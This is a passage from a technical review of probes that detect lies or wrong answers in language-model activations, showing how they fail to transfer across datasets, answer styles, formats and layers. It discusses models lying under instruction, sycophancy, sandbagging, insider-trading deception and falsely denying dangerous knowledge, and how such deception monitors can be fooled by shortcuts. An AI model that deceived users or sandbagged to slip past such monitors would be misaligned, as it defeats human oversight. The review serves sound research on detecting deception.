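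### Why the transfers failed

Based on Kumar's layer check, a poor choice of layer is an unlikely cause. Moving the old weights to the target dataset's best layer lowered the average AUROC by 0.089 for the 12B model and 0.161 for the 27B model. Retraining at that layer recovered only 0.041 and 0.133, respectively. These figures are rough because the averages in this analysis are mismatched.

Kumar takes the remaining gap as evidence that each type of deception has its own place in the model's activations. But the same gap would appear if each probe had learned a different shortcut from its dataset. Retraining a probe at another layer uses the same examples, so the probe can learn the same shortcut again.

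He also rejects the hypothesis that a single direction encodes deception, partly because probes restricted to the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most, had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80. That conclusion doesn't follow, because every linear probe scores examples along one direction, and his unrestricted linear probes reached at least 0.998 on the same data. The lower AUROCs show only that the useful direction is not the one with the most variance.

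His further conclusion that no universal probe is possible is too strong, because a failed transfer rules out only the direction that was tested. For example, when Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, it also detected sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. Probes trained on their other datasets had missed these lies.

### What an instructed-lie probe detects

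Kumar's instructed-lie probes scored correct answers given under the "lie" prompt as highly as real lies, which is good evidence that the probes learned to recognise the prompt.

For the 4B model, Kumar's breakdown of the deceptive test examples has 241 real lies and 159 correct answers. A perfect detector of false answers would rank all the real lies above the honest answers. It could not distinguish the 159 correct answers from the honest ones, so it would order those pairs at chance. Its AUROC on the dataset as labelled would be

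(241 × 1 + 159 × 0.5) / 400 = 0.80.

The actual probe scored 0.998. That is too high for a probe that responds only to whether the answer is false. A probe that recognises the "lie" prompt would score 1. The counts are approximate because Kumar identified lies by checking whether the expected answer appeared in the text. One "lie" in his examples correctly places the musical *South Pacific* in World War II, but the expected string was "WWII". A few such errors would not explain a gap of 0.2. The probe could still be detecting an intention to deceive, which the prompt would also produce.

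The instruction pairs that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used have a related weakness. According to von Klinski and colleagues, all the statements in that dataset are scientific facts, so a "deceptive" example is a true statement placed after an instruction to be dishonest. The training data contains no false statements, and the probe can separate the classes by detecting either the instruction or the reply's failure to follow it.

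Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes respond to disobedience rather than dishonesty, using replies that are either true or obedient but not both. In one example, they ask for 7 + 6 and tell the model to put the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. A lie detector should rate "[11]" as less honest. On such replies, the probe trained on instruction pairs had an AUROC of only 0.170 and the role-play probe 0.393. Both scores are below the 0.5 expected by chance because the probes tended to rate the disobedient reply as the dishonest one.

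The instruction pairs can't be the whole explanation, because another probe, trained on truthful and dishonest replies to identical prompts, scored 0.032 on the same test. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the model's training may be the cause. Developers train chat models to be honest, so lying is itself a form of disobedience, and lying and disobedience may be hard to separate in the activations.

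When true and false answers shared a role prompt, the role-play probe's AUROC fell from 0.941 to 0.819, while the instruction-pair probe's dropped below 0.5. So the two training sets that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used produced probes with different weaknesses, even though both probes came from the same model.

### Changing the style of the answers

Changing the style of the answers can also weaken a probe, even when the kind of lie stays the same. Kumar added style instructions to the prompts, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate", and scored the new answers with the instructed-lie probes. Across eight styles, including Shakespearean, robotic and sarcastic, the mean AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. He suggests that larger models follow the style instruction more faithfully and so overwrite the signal the probe had learned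 to detect.

He then trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on the original data plus four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. The scores recovered almost completely. But probes trained without any styles in the same experiment also recovered most of the loss.

| Mean AUROC on the four held-out styles | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, probe trained without styles | 0.78 | 0.49 |
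| Second experiment, probe trained without styles | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Second experiment, probe trained with four styles | 0.98 | 0.98 |

For the 27B model, the AUROC rose by 0.44 before Kumar added any styled examples to the probe's training data, and by another 0.06 after he added them. He attributes the first increase to selecting a new layer during the second experiment, layer 34 instead of layer 27. The varied data may therefore have helped mainly in choosing a better layer. This doesn't explain why the 4B model's score without styled examples also rose.

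This undercuts Kumar's conclusion that narrow training data caused the collapse. It also shows a limit of ordinary held-out tests. Probes at both layers were close to perfect on the original data, so a researcher could not have told from those scores that one layer was much more fragile than the other.

The styled datasets kept the original pair of prompts, "Answer honestly" and "Deliberately give a false answer". A probe could therefore work across all eight styles by becoming better at recognising these instructions. Kumar thinks the equal scores for real lies and correct answers support this explanation.

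### A smaller replication

A researcher working alone has since run a similar test outside the Gemma 3 family, on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The test used the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging responses released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Each probe was trained on one dataset and scored on the other two, giving six cross-dataset scores per model and 30 in total.

Probes had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from their own dataset, depending on the model. When tested on a different dataset, they averaged 0.468 across 30 combinations of model, training dataset and test dataset. Transfer was worst from role-play to sandbagging, where AUROCs ranged from 0.157 to 0.273 across the five models, which means the probes' rankings were consistently inverted. Without those five results, the mean is about 0.52, close to chance, so the probes had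 typically learned nothing useful for the other dataset.

The five models' agreement on this inversion is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five processed the same text, written by a 70B model, and a peculiarity of that text would affect all of them. The format also changed along with the kind of deception, from free-form dialogue in the role-play answers to multiple choice in the sandbagging answers. Even the 1B model had a near-perfect score within the sandbagging dataset. Such a small model seems unlikely to detect when a much larger one is hiding its ability, so the probe may well have found a surface difference between the classes.

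The role-play dataset was also small, with 84 honest dialogues, and its held-out score ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random split. Nobody has independently checked the work. It doesn't contradict the original result, since it didn't test the 70B model or train on instruction pairs. But its results make it less likely that Kumar's poor transfer scores are specific to Gemma 3 or to his datasets.

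### Lies that the models told themselves

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) gives a better basis for such tests. It contains seven datasets with a total of 72,863 lies and honest responses generated by four open-weight models. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, which is defined as what the model says consistently when it has no reason to lie. This definition excludes ordinary mistakes.

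The datasets differ in why the model lies. In "instructed deception", a system prompt tells it to. In the "convincing game", it has to persuade the user of a false description of itself. In "harm-pressure choice", a user who states a harmful purpose asks a multiple-choice question, and the model picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. In "harm-pressure knowledge report", the same kind of user asks only whether the model knows the answer, and the model falsely denies knowing it. Another dataset covers insider trading, and the remaining two use models that researchers fine-tuned to lie.

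In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) computed a transfer matrix for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using the five datasets that don't need fine-tuned models, plus a set of instruction pairs. At layer 40, the middle layer, probes averaged 0.983 on their own dataset and 0.732 on the others. Six of the 30 cross-dataset scores were below 0.5. These results are clearly better than Kumar's averages, but differences in model, data and token positions could all contribute. Model size alone doesn't explain the gap, because the cross-dataset average for Qwen2.5-72B, which is similar in size, was only 0.559.

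The matrix can be compared with the original claim because both use the same Llama model. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on instruction pairs at layer 40 and found that it inverted on the benchmark's insider-trading dataset. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported AUROCs of at least 0.96 across their test sets, including insider trading, with probes from around layer 22. The two studies used different insider-trading transcripts, so the difference in layer may not be the only cause. Still, success on one set of these transcripts doesn't guarantee success on another.

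No single layer worked best on all five datasets. At layer 20, the benchmark's own instruction-pair probe averaged 0.682 overall but scored only 0.12 on the knowledge-report dataset, which implies an average of about 0.82 on the other four. At layer 40, the same recipe scored 0.936 on knowledge reports, which raised the overall mean to 0.778 even though the average on the other four fell to about 0.74.

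Detection rates were also far below the original 95–99%. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold separately for each dataset, so that it flagged 1% of that dataset's honest answers, the layer-40 probe detected 32% of the lies on average. With the benchmark's usual threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, this probe detected none of the 139 lies in the knowledge-report dataset, despite its AUROC of 0.936 there.

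### When a lie and the truth use the same words

The knowledge-report dataset has produced the most extreme scores in this literature. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested several kinds of probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, at 20% and 66% of the model's depth. They trained the probes on labelled examples in the style of the benchmark plus 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of truthful and dishonest chat replies. They also trained a separate probe on half of each test dataset to estimate how well the classes can be separated there.

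| Test dataset | Transferred logistic probe, 20% depth | Transferred logistic probe, 66% depth | Probe trained on the test dataset, 20% depth | Probe trained on the test dataset, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret (fine-tuned model) | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

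The probes in the last two columns had an additional advantage because they used activations from after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. The gap between the columns therefore reflects a change in method as well as in training data.

More complex probes didn't solve the problem. Five designs, including one that uses products of activation values, all had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 on knowledge reports at both depths. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways.

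A simpler explanation is that the probes respond to the wording of a denial. For Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset deny knowing the answer, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. Al Zami and colleagues calculated that a rule that flags every denial as a lie would have an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. The reverse rule, which gives denials a low score, would get 0.084, not far from the 0.12 of the benchmark's own probe.

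Wording can explain only part of the inversion for Mistral. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a version of the data in which all 697 of Mistral's lies are denials, as are 1,073 of its 1,661 honest answers. A rule that gave every denial the same low score would rank the lies below the other 588 honest answers and tie them with the 1,073 honest denials, for an AUROC of 0.5 × 1,073 / 1,661 = 0.32. The probes scored lower, at 0.12 to 0.19, so they must also have ranked false denials below true ones, perhaps because the two groups answer different questions.

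Even a very high or very low AUROC is weak evidence on this dataset. Al Zami and colleagues scored Llama's answers along 1,000 random directions at layer 40. The top 2.5% of these directions had AUROCs above 0.926, nearly as high as the trained probe's 0.936. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.926 into 0.074, so a random direction is about as likely to produce a strong inversion. This is probably because the replies fall into two groups worded so differently that almost any direction separates them one way or the other. Moustafa and colleagues report no comparison with random directions for Mistral. The agreement among their probes adds little evidence, since all of them were trained on the same examples.

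To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest answers for Llama. The trained probe's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.779, and the random directions reached 0.733. For Mistral, with 494 lies and 729 honest answers, a probe trained the same way scored about 0.77, against 0.755 for random directions. There may be a real signal about what the model knows, but it is much weaker than the uncontrolled score suggests. The lies and honest answers still respond to different questions, so part of the remaining signal could come from the topic.

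### More examples, larger probes and more kinds of lie

Goyal and colleagues tested whether too little training data explained the poor transfer, using the same benchmark and all four of its models. They trained small neural-network probes on between 100 and 3,000 transcripts of instructed deception, then scored them without retraining on three other kinds of lie, from the convincing game and the two harm-pressure datasets. With the most data and activations from six layers, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on the new ones.

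Results varied greatly between the new kinds. For Llama, the gap was 0.18 on the convincing game, whose prompts can also tell the model to lie. On harm-pressure choice, the probe scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. The probes' text inputs left out the system prompt, but the model had processed it, so its activations could still carry the instruction to lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this information helped on the convincing game and was missing in the harm-pressure datasets, where no system prompt asks for deception.

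Training on more data improved probes' scores on the kind of lie they were trained on, but tended to lower them on other kinds. For probes with access to activations, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised AUROC on instructed deception, the trained kind, by about 0.06. It lowered average AUROC on the other kinds by 0.015 to 0.028, depending on how many layers the probe could use, and this decline began only after about 560 transcripts. More data did help for Gemma on the convincing game and for Qwen on harm-pressure choice. Probes that used only the text and summary statistics about token probabilities showed no comparable decline, which fits the idea that activations give a probe more dataset-specific features to learn.

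However, the extra transcripts were not very diverse. The dataset has only about 450 statements per model, each with 6 to 12 transcripts. For Llama and Mistral, a training set of 1,800 transcripts already included every statement, so the last 1,200 added only repeated attempts at the same statements. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding more examples of one kind of lie, but not the effect of adding more variety.

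Increasing the number of probe parameters 25-fold raised the AUROC by 0.030 on new kinds of lie and by 0.023 on the trained kind, instructed deception. Both gains are small compared with the 0.32 gap in AUROC between new and trained kinds. On instructed deception, logistic regression did about as well as the best neural-network probe, so that task gave little reason to use a more complex probe.

The evidence on varied training data is mixed. DolusChat labels its lies as fabrications, omissions or exaggerations, and Moustafa and colleagues compared probes trained on each type with probes trained on all three. The probes trained on all three were not the best on any test dataset, and at 20% depth they were the worst on average. The best single type to train on varied by test dataset. For example, probes trained on omissions worked best for knowledge reports at both depths, and probes trained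 on exaggerations worked best for the convincing game at 20% depth. They ran no significance tests, so small differences between the types may be noise.

Al Zami and colleagues found that pooling training datasets helped. For each of their six Llama datasets, they trained a probe on the other five together. These probes averaged 0.850 on the excluded datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. When they left out knowledge reports, the pooled probes averaged 0.915.

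The results may differ because the two sets of training data vary in different ways. The three types of lie in DolusChat share a source and a general format, so a shortcut that works for one type may work for all three. The six Llama datasets differ in their prompts, answer formats and the model's reason for lying, so fewer shortcuts fit every training example. No experiment has yet separated these factors by varying the type of lie and the format independently.

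Researchers have responded in two opposite ways. Natarajan and colleagues propose probes that each target one kind of deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) instead uses 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data to train general lie detectors. About three quarters of these transcripts are synthetic extensions of existing datasets, and only 5.5% contain step-by-step reasoning, so even this collection covers some settings thinly.

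## Tests across tasks: correctness and uncertainty

To label an answer as a lie, a researcher has to know what the model believes. A related kind of probe avoids this requirement by predicting whether the model's answer is correct. It may read activations at the end of the question, before the model has answered, or during and after the answer. Its output can serve as a confidence score, so a person can check the answers that score lowest. Predicting correctness differs from judging whether a statement in the prompt is true, because the model has to produce the answer itself.

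### Where the labels come from

The labels usually come from an answer key, so nobody has to establish the model's beliefs or motives. A short program can mark yes/no and multiple-choice answers, but free text is harder. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic marking with a person's marking of 100 answers from each of three datasets. On the science questions in SciQ, marking by word overlap with the reference answer matched the person's marks 56% of the time, while marking by a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched them 94% of the time.

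Judges can also fail badly. The same model marked all 104 claims in a sample about books as true. Srey and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.4-Mini for long texts, where it agreed better with people. It marked 33% of Qwen-3-8B's claims as correct in one set of biographies, for which it had reference evidence, and 67% in a second set, for which it had none. The two sets covered different people, so the evidence may not explain the whole difference. But if a probe is trained on one set and tested on the other, the way claims are marked could change as well as the subject.

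Even with a perfect answer key, correctness labels don't distinguish lucky guesses from answers the model knew. A model that guesses on yes/no questions is right about half the time, and its activations may look the same whether the guess was right or wrong. This limits the AUROC any probe can reach.

### Above chance on 587 of 600 pairs

The probes in the 25×25 matrices from Mehrafarin and Konstas predict a related label, which is positive if copying an activation from step-by-step reasoning into a direct-answer run leads to the right answer. The label can be positive even if the original reasoning ended in a wrong answer.

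For both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, 587 of the 600 off-diagonal cells were above 0.5. Both models' probes transferred better within a reasoning type than between types, averaging 0.71 versus 0.65 for Llama and 0.67 versus 0.62 for Qwen. When Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the type labels among the tasks 100,000 times, no shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one.

The probes could have relied on an activation's position in the chain of reasoning, since copying an early activation works more often than copying a late one. To test this, control probes were trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. Shuffling kept the success rate at each position the same but removed the labels' dependence on which question an activation came from. On other tasks, the control probes averaged only 0.52 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. The real probes did better than the controls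 in at least 581 of the 600 cells for each model, so position explains very little of the transfer.

This is good evidence that the tasks share some structure, but the count of 587 gives equal weight to an AUROC of 0.51 and one of 0.90. We can use the bell-curve formula from the section on transfer matrices to estimate what the averages would mean in practice. Suppose an operator sets a threshold that flags 10% of the activations that fail, and that 17% of all activations succeed, the average for Llama.

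| Tested on | Mean AUROC | Successful activations flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's own task | 0.84 | 54% | 53% |
| Another task of the same type | 0.71 | 31% | 39% |
| A task of a different type | 0.65 | 24% | 33% |

If you picked activations at random, 17% of your flags would be correct. A probe from a different type of task nearly doubles that, which could help someone shortlist activations to try. It would make a poor alarm, because it would miss three quarters of the cases and two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

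Transfer between tasks also didn't produce a direction that improved the model's answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a direction for each question from the average activations from its successful and failed runs. Rotating the direct run's activation towards this direction raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%. Building the direction required the answer key for each question, so the method can't be used to answer new ones. Averaging the directions over a task left accuracy at 46%, even on the questions used to compute the average.

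### Changing the format of the answer

Srey and colleagues tested probes for the correctness of the model's own answers. They used seven datasets in three formats: short answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes/no answers (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC). They kept the training procedure fixed and compared 19 kinds of input to the probe, including:

- **Mean activation:** the average over all layers and generated tokens.
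- **Last activation:** the final layer's activation at the last generated token.
- **Lookback ratio:** for each of the model's attention heads, the share of attention that goes to the prompt rather than to the text generated so far.
- **Top-10 probabilities:** the ten highest next-token probabilities, averaged over the answer.
- **Entropy:** how widely the model spreads its next-token probability, averaged over the answer.
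- **Covariance determinant:** a single number for how much activations differ between layers.
- **Internal variance:** entropy, the covariance determinant and a second measure of how much the layers differ, making three numbers in total.

In the table below, the first column of scores shows averages over five models, while the other two are for Qwen-3-8B alone. The drop from the second column to the third is therefore more reliable than comparisons with the first.

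| Input to the probe | Same dataset, five models | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Last activation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Top-10 probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Entropy | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Covariance determinant | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

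The lookback ratio did best on a new dataset in the same format but was close to chance when the format changed. Internal variance did almost as well in the new format. Srey and colleagues suggest that raw activations and attention patterns carry task-specific biases. A probe with thousands of inputs can learn the peculiarities of one answer format much more easily than a probe with three. They also found that more complex probes generally transferred worse, which supports this explanation.

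But having few inputs is not enough for a probe to transfer well. The top-10 probabilities transferred less well to new formats than the mean activation did, and entropy alone scored below chance. The advantage comes mainly from the measures of how activations differ between layers. It may also depend on the model, because the order of the features changed substantially for Gemma-3-12B.

A probe on the covariance determinant appears to do better on new datasets than on the one it was trained on, but this is probably an artefact of using a single input. A linear probe with one input x computes wx + b, so only the sign of w affects how it ranks answers, and its AUROC on any test set can be only A or 1 − A. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders. The average AUROC for a single-input probe therefore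 depends heavily on how often training finds the right sign, and training on a different dataset can give a better sign by luck.

### From short answers to long texts

In a harder test, Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 answers pooled from all seven datasets, then used them to check individual claims in longer texts. The models wrote about people, artworks, books, cities and other subjects. These are mean AUROCs over eight sets of texts:

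| Method | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last activation | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Probe on the lookback ratio | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Probe on internal variance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Entropy, without training | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

For Qwen and Llama, the probe on internal variance was far better than the probe on the last activation. But it did no better than entropy, which is one of its three inputs and needs no labels when used directly. An untrained entropy score also avoids the wrong-sign problem, because the researcher decides in advance that higher entropy means a less reliable claim. Other pretrained probes did slightly better, but none clearly beat the best untrained method on all three models.

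Training on labels from longer texts didn't prevent the drop in scores on other datasets either. A probe on Qwen's last activation, trained on 256 claims from one set of biographies, scored 0.78 on other claims from that set and averaged 0.62 on the eight other sets.

These probes may not measure the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. In a further experiment, Srey and colleagues gave Qwen-3-8B's claims to a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and ran probes on the smaller model's internal signals. The probe on internal variance averaged 0.69, about the same as the 0.68 obtained with Qwen-3-8B's own signals. A similar score is therefore possible without access to the internal state of the model that wrote the claims. The probe may be detecting claims that many models would be uncertain about, such as those about obscure facts.

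### Format, subject or difficulty

Probes transfer well between some tasks, and in the experiments by Srey and colleagues, a shared format seems to matter more than a shared subject. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, SciQ covers science and PopQA asks about little-known people and things, yet all three are in the same format group, and transfer within groups was strong for several features. However, a judge model marked the short answers, while a program marked the yes/no and multiple-choice answers, so switching between short answers and another format also changed how the labels were made.

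In Llama, Mehrafarin and Konstas similarly found that probes transferred better among three arithmetic tasks than between those tasks and other types of task, where the averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.63. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that arithmetic tasks share a way of encoding the difference between successful and failed activations. But the three arithmetic tasks were also the only ones with numeric answers, so the shared format could explain the result equally well.

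A shared subject is not enough for probes to transfer between tasks. For Qwen, transfer to tasks about causes and common sense averaged only 0.52 to 0.57, even from other tasks of that type. The three hardest targets all had two possible answers, which makes lucky successes more common. Luck can't fully explain the weak transfer, because Qwen's probes did much better on other two-answer tasks with a similar share of successful activations, such as following directions on a map-like grid.

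Very similar tasks could also inflate the averages. One logic puzzle and one puzzle about swapped objects each appear in three versions, with three, five or seven objects. Pairs of these versions account for 12 of the 92 same-type cells. But they can't explain all of Llama's advantage within types. If the other 80 cells had averaged 0.654, the same as transfer between types, the 12 cells would have had to average above 1 to produce the observed 0.710.

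There is little direct evidence about how question difficulty affects probes. A probe's score on its own task had no significant correlation with the model's accuracy on that task, but this doesn't show whether a probe trained on easy questions works on hard ones. Neither study asked the same questions in two formats, which would be the cleanest way to separate the effect of format from the effect of subject.

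### Controlling for the length of the response

Models that reason step by step tend to write more when they get a question wrong. A confidence score can therefore predict errors by tracking length, and this shortcut could work on many benchmarks. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured how much this shortcut contributes to error prediction, using three reasoning models and four benchmarks.

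For each combination of model, benchmark and random seed, they sorted the responses by token count and divided them into ten roughly equal groups. They then computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. This removes comparisons between short and long responses, so ranking a long wrong answer as less certain than a short right one doesn't raise a score's AUROC.

For example, suppose 90 of 100 short answers are right, but only 50 of 100 long answers are. If every long answer gets the same high uncertainty score and every short answer gets the same low one, the overall AUROC is 0.74. Within each length group, all the scores are tied, so the length-controlled AUROC is 0.5.

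The averages from the real experiment were as follows.

| Score | Ordinary AUROC | AUROC after controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| TokUR (compares runs with slightly altered weights) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Feature-Gaps (directions fitted with labelled data) | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Mean entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| U-Lens | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Before the control, counting tokens did about as well as Feature-Gaps, the only supervised method in the comparison. TokUR's score fell the most after the control among the other methods shown. The token count still scored slightly above 0.5 because responses within a group were not exactly the same length.

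Braun and colleagues propose U-Lens, a method that uses no correctness labels. It maps published lists of words that express doubt or certainty to directions in the model's activations. It then measures how closely the activation at the end of the reasoning aligns with the doubt directions, and multiplies this by the mean entropy. They report that U-Lens transfers between benchmarks more reliably than supervised methods. This is plausible, since a method that never fits correctness labels can't learn the peculiarities of a training benchmark.

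Comparing only responses of similar length can also remove useful information about difficulty, because hard questions often lead to both longer responses and more errors. For Magistral, one of the three models, counting tokens had an AUROC of 0.68 without length control, and U-Lens had 0.66. With length control, counting tokens fell to 0.52 and U-Lens rose to 0.68. Counting tokens was therefore slightly better for simply finding Magistral's wrong answers, but the controlled score is a better measure of whether a method detects anything beyond length.

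The same check is useful for the off-diagonal entries of a transfer matrix, where a probe is trained on one benchmark and tested on another, because two benchmarks can easily share length as a shortcut. A probe that has learned only that correct answers are short will fail, or even give inverted predictions, on a task where correct answers are long.

### When a score of 0.8 no longer means 80%

A confidence score is calibrated if answers that score 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Calibration is separate from ranking right answers above wrong ones. A common measure of it is the expected calibration error, where zero is perfect. To compute it, Srey and colleagues sorted answers into ten bands by score, measured the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each band, and averaged these gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

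Calibration was poor even without transfer. The probe on the mean activation had the best average AUROC (0.83) but a calibration error of 0.23. Internal variance had a lower AUROC (0.76) and a smaller calibration error (0.15). A probe can also be well calibrated without separating correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, if the model is right 70% of the time on a task, a probe that always outputs 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but gives every answer the same score.

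Calibration can fail under transfer simply because the new task is harder. When Llama 3.1 8B answered directly, without reasoning, it was right on 64% of StrategyQA questions and 9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Suppose a perfectly calibrated probe from StrategyQA transferred ideally, with the same spread of scores among right answers and the same spread among wrong ones. Its AUROC would not change at all. But the odds that an answer with a given score is right would become

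new odds = old odds × (odds of a right answer on the new task) / (odds on the old task).

A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 on StrategyQA. On GSM8K, the odds would be 4 × (0.09 / 0.91) / (0.64 / 0.36) = 0.22, or a probability of about 18%. An operator who trusted answers that scored 0.8 would be wrong most of the time, even though the probe ranked answers as well as it did on StrategyQA.

Balancing the training data can have the same effect. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained their probes on equal numbers of successful and failed activations, although only 17% succeeded on average for Llama. By the same formula, a score of 0.8 from a probe calibrated on the balanced data would correspond to about a 45% chance of success in the original data. This doesn't affect their results, because they report only AUROC, but it would matter to anyone who used the scores as probabilities.

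In the StrategyQA example, lowering the probe's offset b by about 2.9 would restore calibration without changing the ranking. Choosing the size of this shift requires an estimate of the model's accuracy on the new task, which can come from a sample of marked answers. In real transfers, the spread of scores within each class can also change, and then a single shift is not enough. Srey and colleagues found that ranking and calibration did not always change together when they moved probes between datasets, so a good transfer AUROC doesn't justify keeping the old threshold.

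## Tests that change the prompt or the way the model is run

A probe can also fail on the same examples when the prompt or the way the model is run changes. To test for this, researchers keep the statements or questions fixed and vary the surrounding instructions, the reasoning mode, the decoding method, or the numerical precision.

Each activation depends on all the text up to its position, so instructions and conversation turns that come before a statement change the activations over it. An instruction that comes after the statement can't change them.

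A decoding rule picks the next token after the model has computed its activations and turned them into a probability for each possible token. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token, and sampling draws one at random. Majority voting samples several complete answers and keeps the most common one. These rules cannot change the activations on the prompt, but they can change the text that follows, the activations on that text, and any labels that depend on it.

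Suppose each sampled answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right, and all the wrong answers are the same. A majority vote over five answers is then right 68% of the time, and at least one of the five is right 99% of the time. A probe at the end of the prompt gets the same activation in each case but has to predict a different outcome.

| What changes | Activations on the same text | Text the model writes |
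|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the text | Change | Can change |
| Instruction after the text | Stay the same | Can change |
| Reasoning level, when the prompt sets it | Change | Changes |
| Decoding rule | Stay the same | Can change |
| Batch size or number format | Change by rounding errors | Changes occasionally |
| Compressed (quantised) weights | Change | Can change |

### Negation and the two truth directions

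Early research on truth probes ran into this kind of problem with negation, as Poulis and colleagues recount. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that classifiers others had trained to separate true from false statements failed on negated versions. Marks and Tegmark then reported truth directions that transferred between topics and sentence structures, but their results were for particular layers and for factual statements given without instructions. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained the failures on negation with two directions: a general direction **t**_G that separates true from false in every sentence, and a polarity direction **t**_P that reverses when the sentence is negated.

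A small calculation shows how this can invert a probe. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

τ **t**_G + τp **t**_P.

In affirmative sentences p is always 1, so true and false statements differ along **t**_G + **t**_P. If the two directions are at right angles and the noise is equal in all directions, a probe trained on affirmative sentences learns **w** = **t**_G + **t**_P. Its score on a negated sentence, apart from a constant, is

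τ(‖**t**_G‖² − ‖**t**_P‖²).

The probe scores true negated statements above false ones if **t**_G is longer than **t**_P, and below them if **t**_P is longer. If the two are equally long, the probe performs at chance.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and the general direction explained about 0.1. Each explained about 0.33 at layer 12, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Probes trained on plain statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but such probes worked on negated statements too in the middle layers.

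Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing and not a universal property of how models represent truth. The two directions still account for both the failure and the recovery, so the revision mainly limits where the finding applies. It also shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of layer. Probes on plain city statements were nearly perfect on held-out examples from layer 4 onwards, so those scores could not have been used to predict that an early-layer probe would invert.

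Results may also depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the direction learned from affirmative statements and the general truth direction agree more closely in more capable models, so an inversion in a small model is weak evidence that a more capable model will show one too.

### Nine tasks under different instructions

To find out how far truth directions carry, Poulis and colleagues built six factual tasks about cities and three arithmetic tasks.

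| Task | What the statement claims |
|---|---|
| F0 | One fact, such as which country Paris is in |
| F1 | One negated fact |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" |
| F3 | How many of two cities are in a given country |
| F4 | How many of five cities are in a given country |
| F5 | How many of six cities are in each of two countries |
| A1 | The result of one arithmetic operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52 |
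| A2 | The result of two operations |
| A3 | The result of three operations |

False arithmetic statements were off by at most 10, so the error was not obvious. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. Each combination of task, layer and prompt template had its own probe, so Llama-3.1-8B, with 9 tasks and 32 layers, had 288 probes per template.

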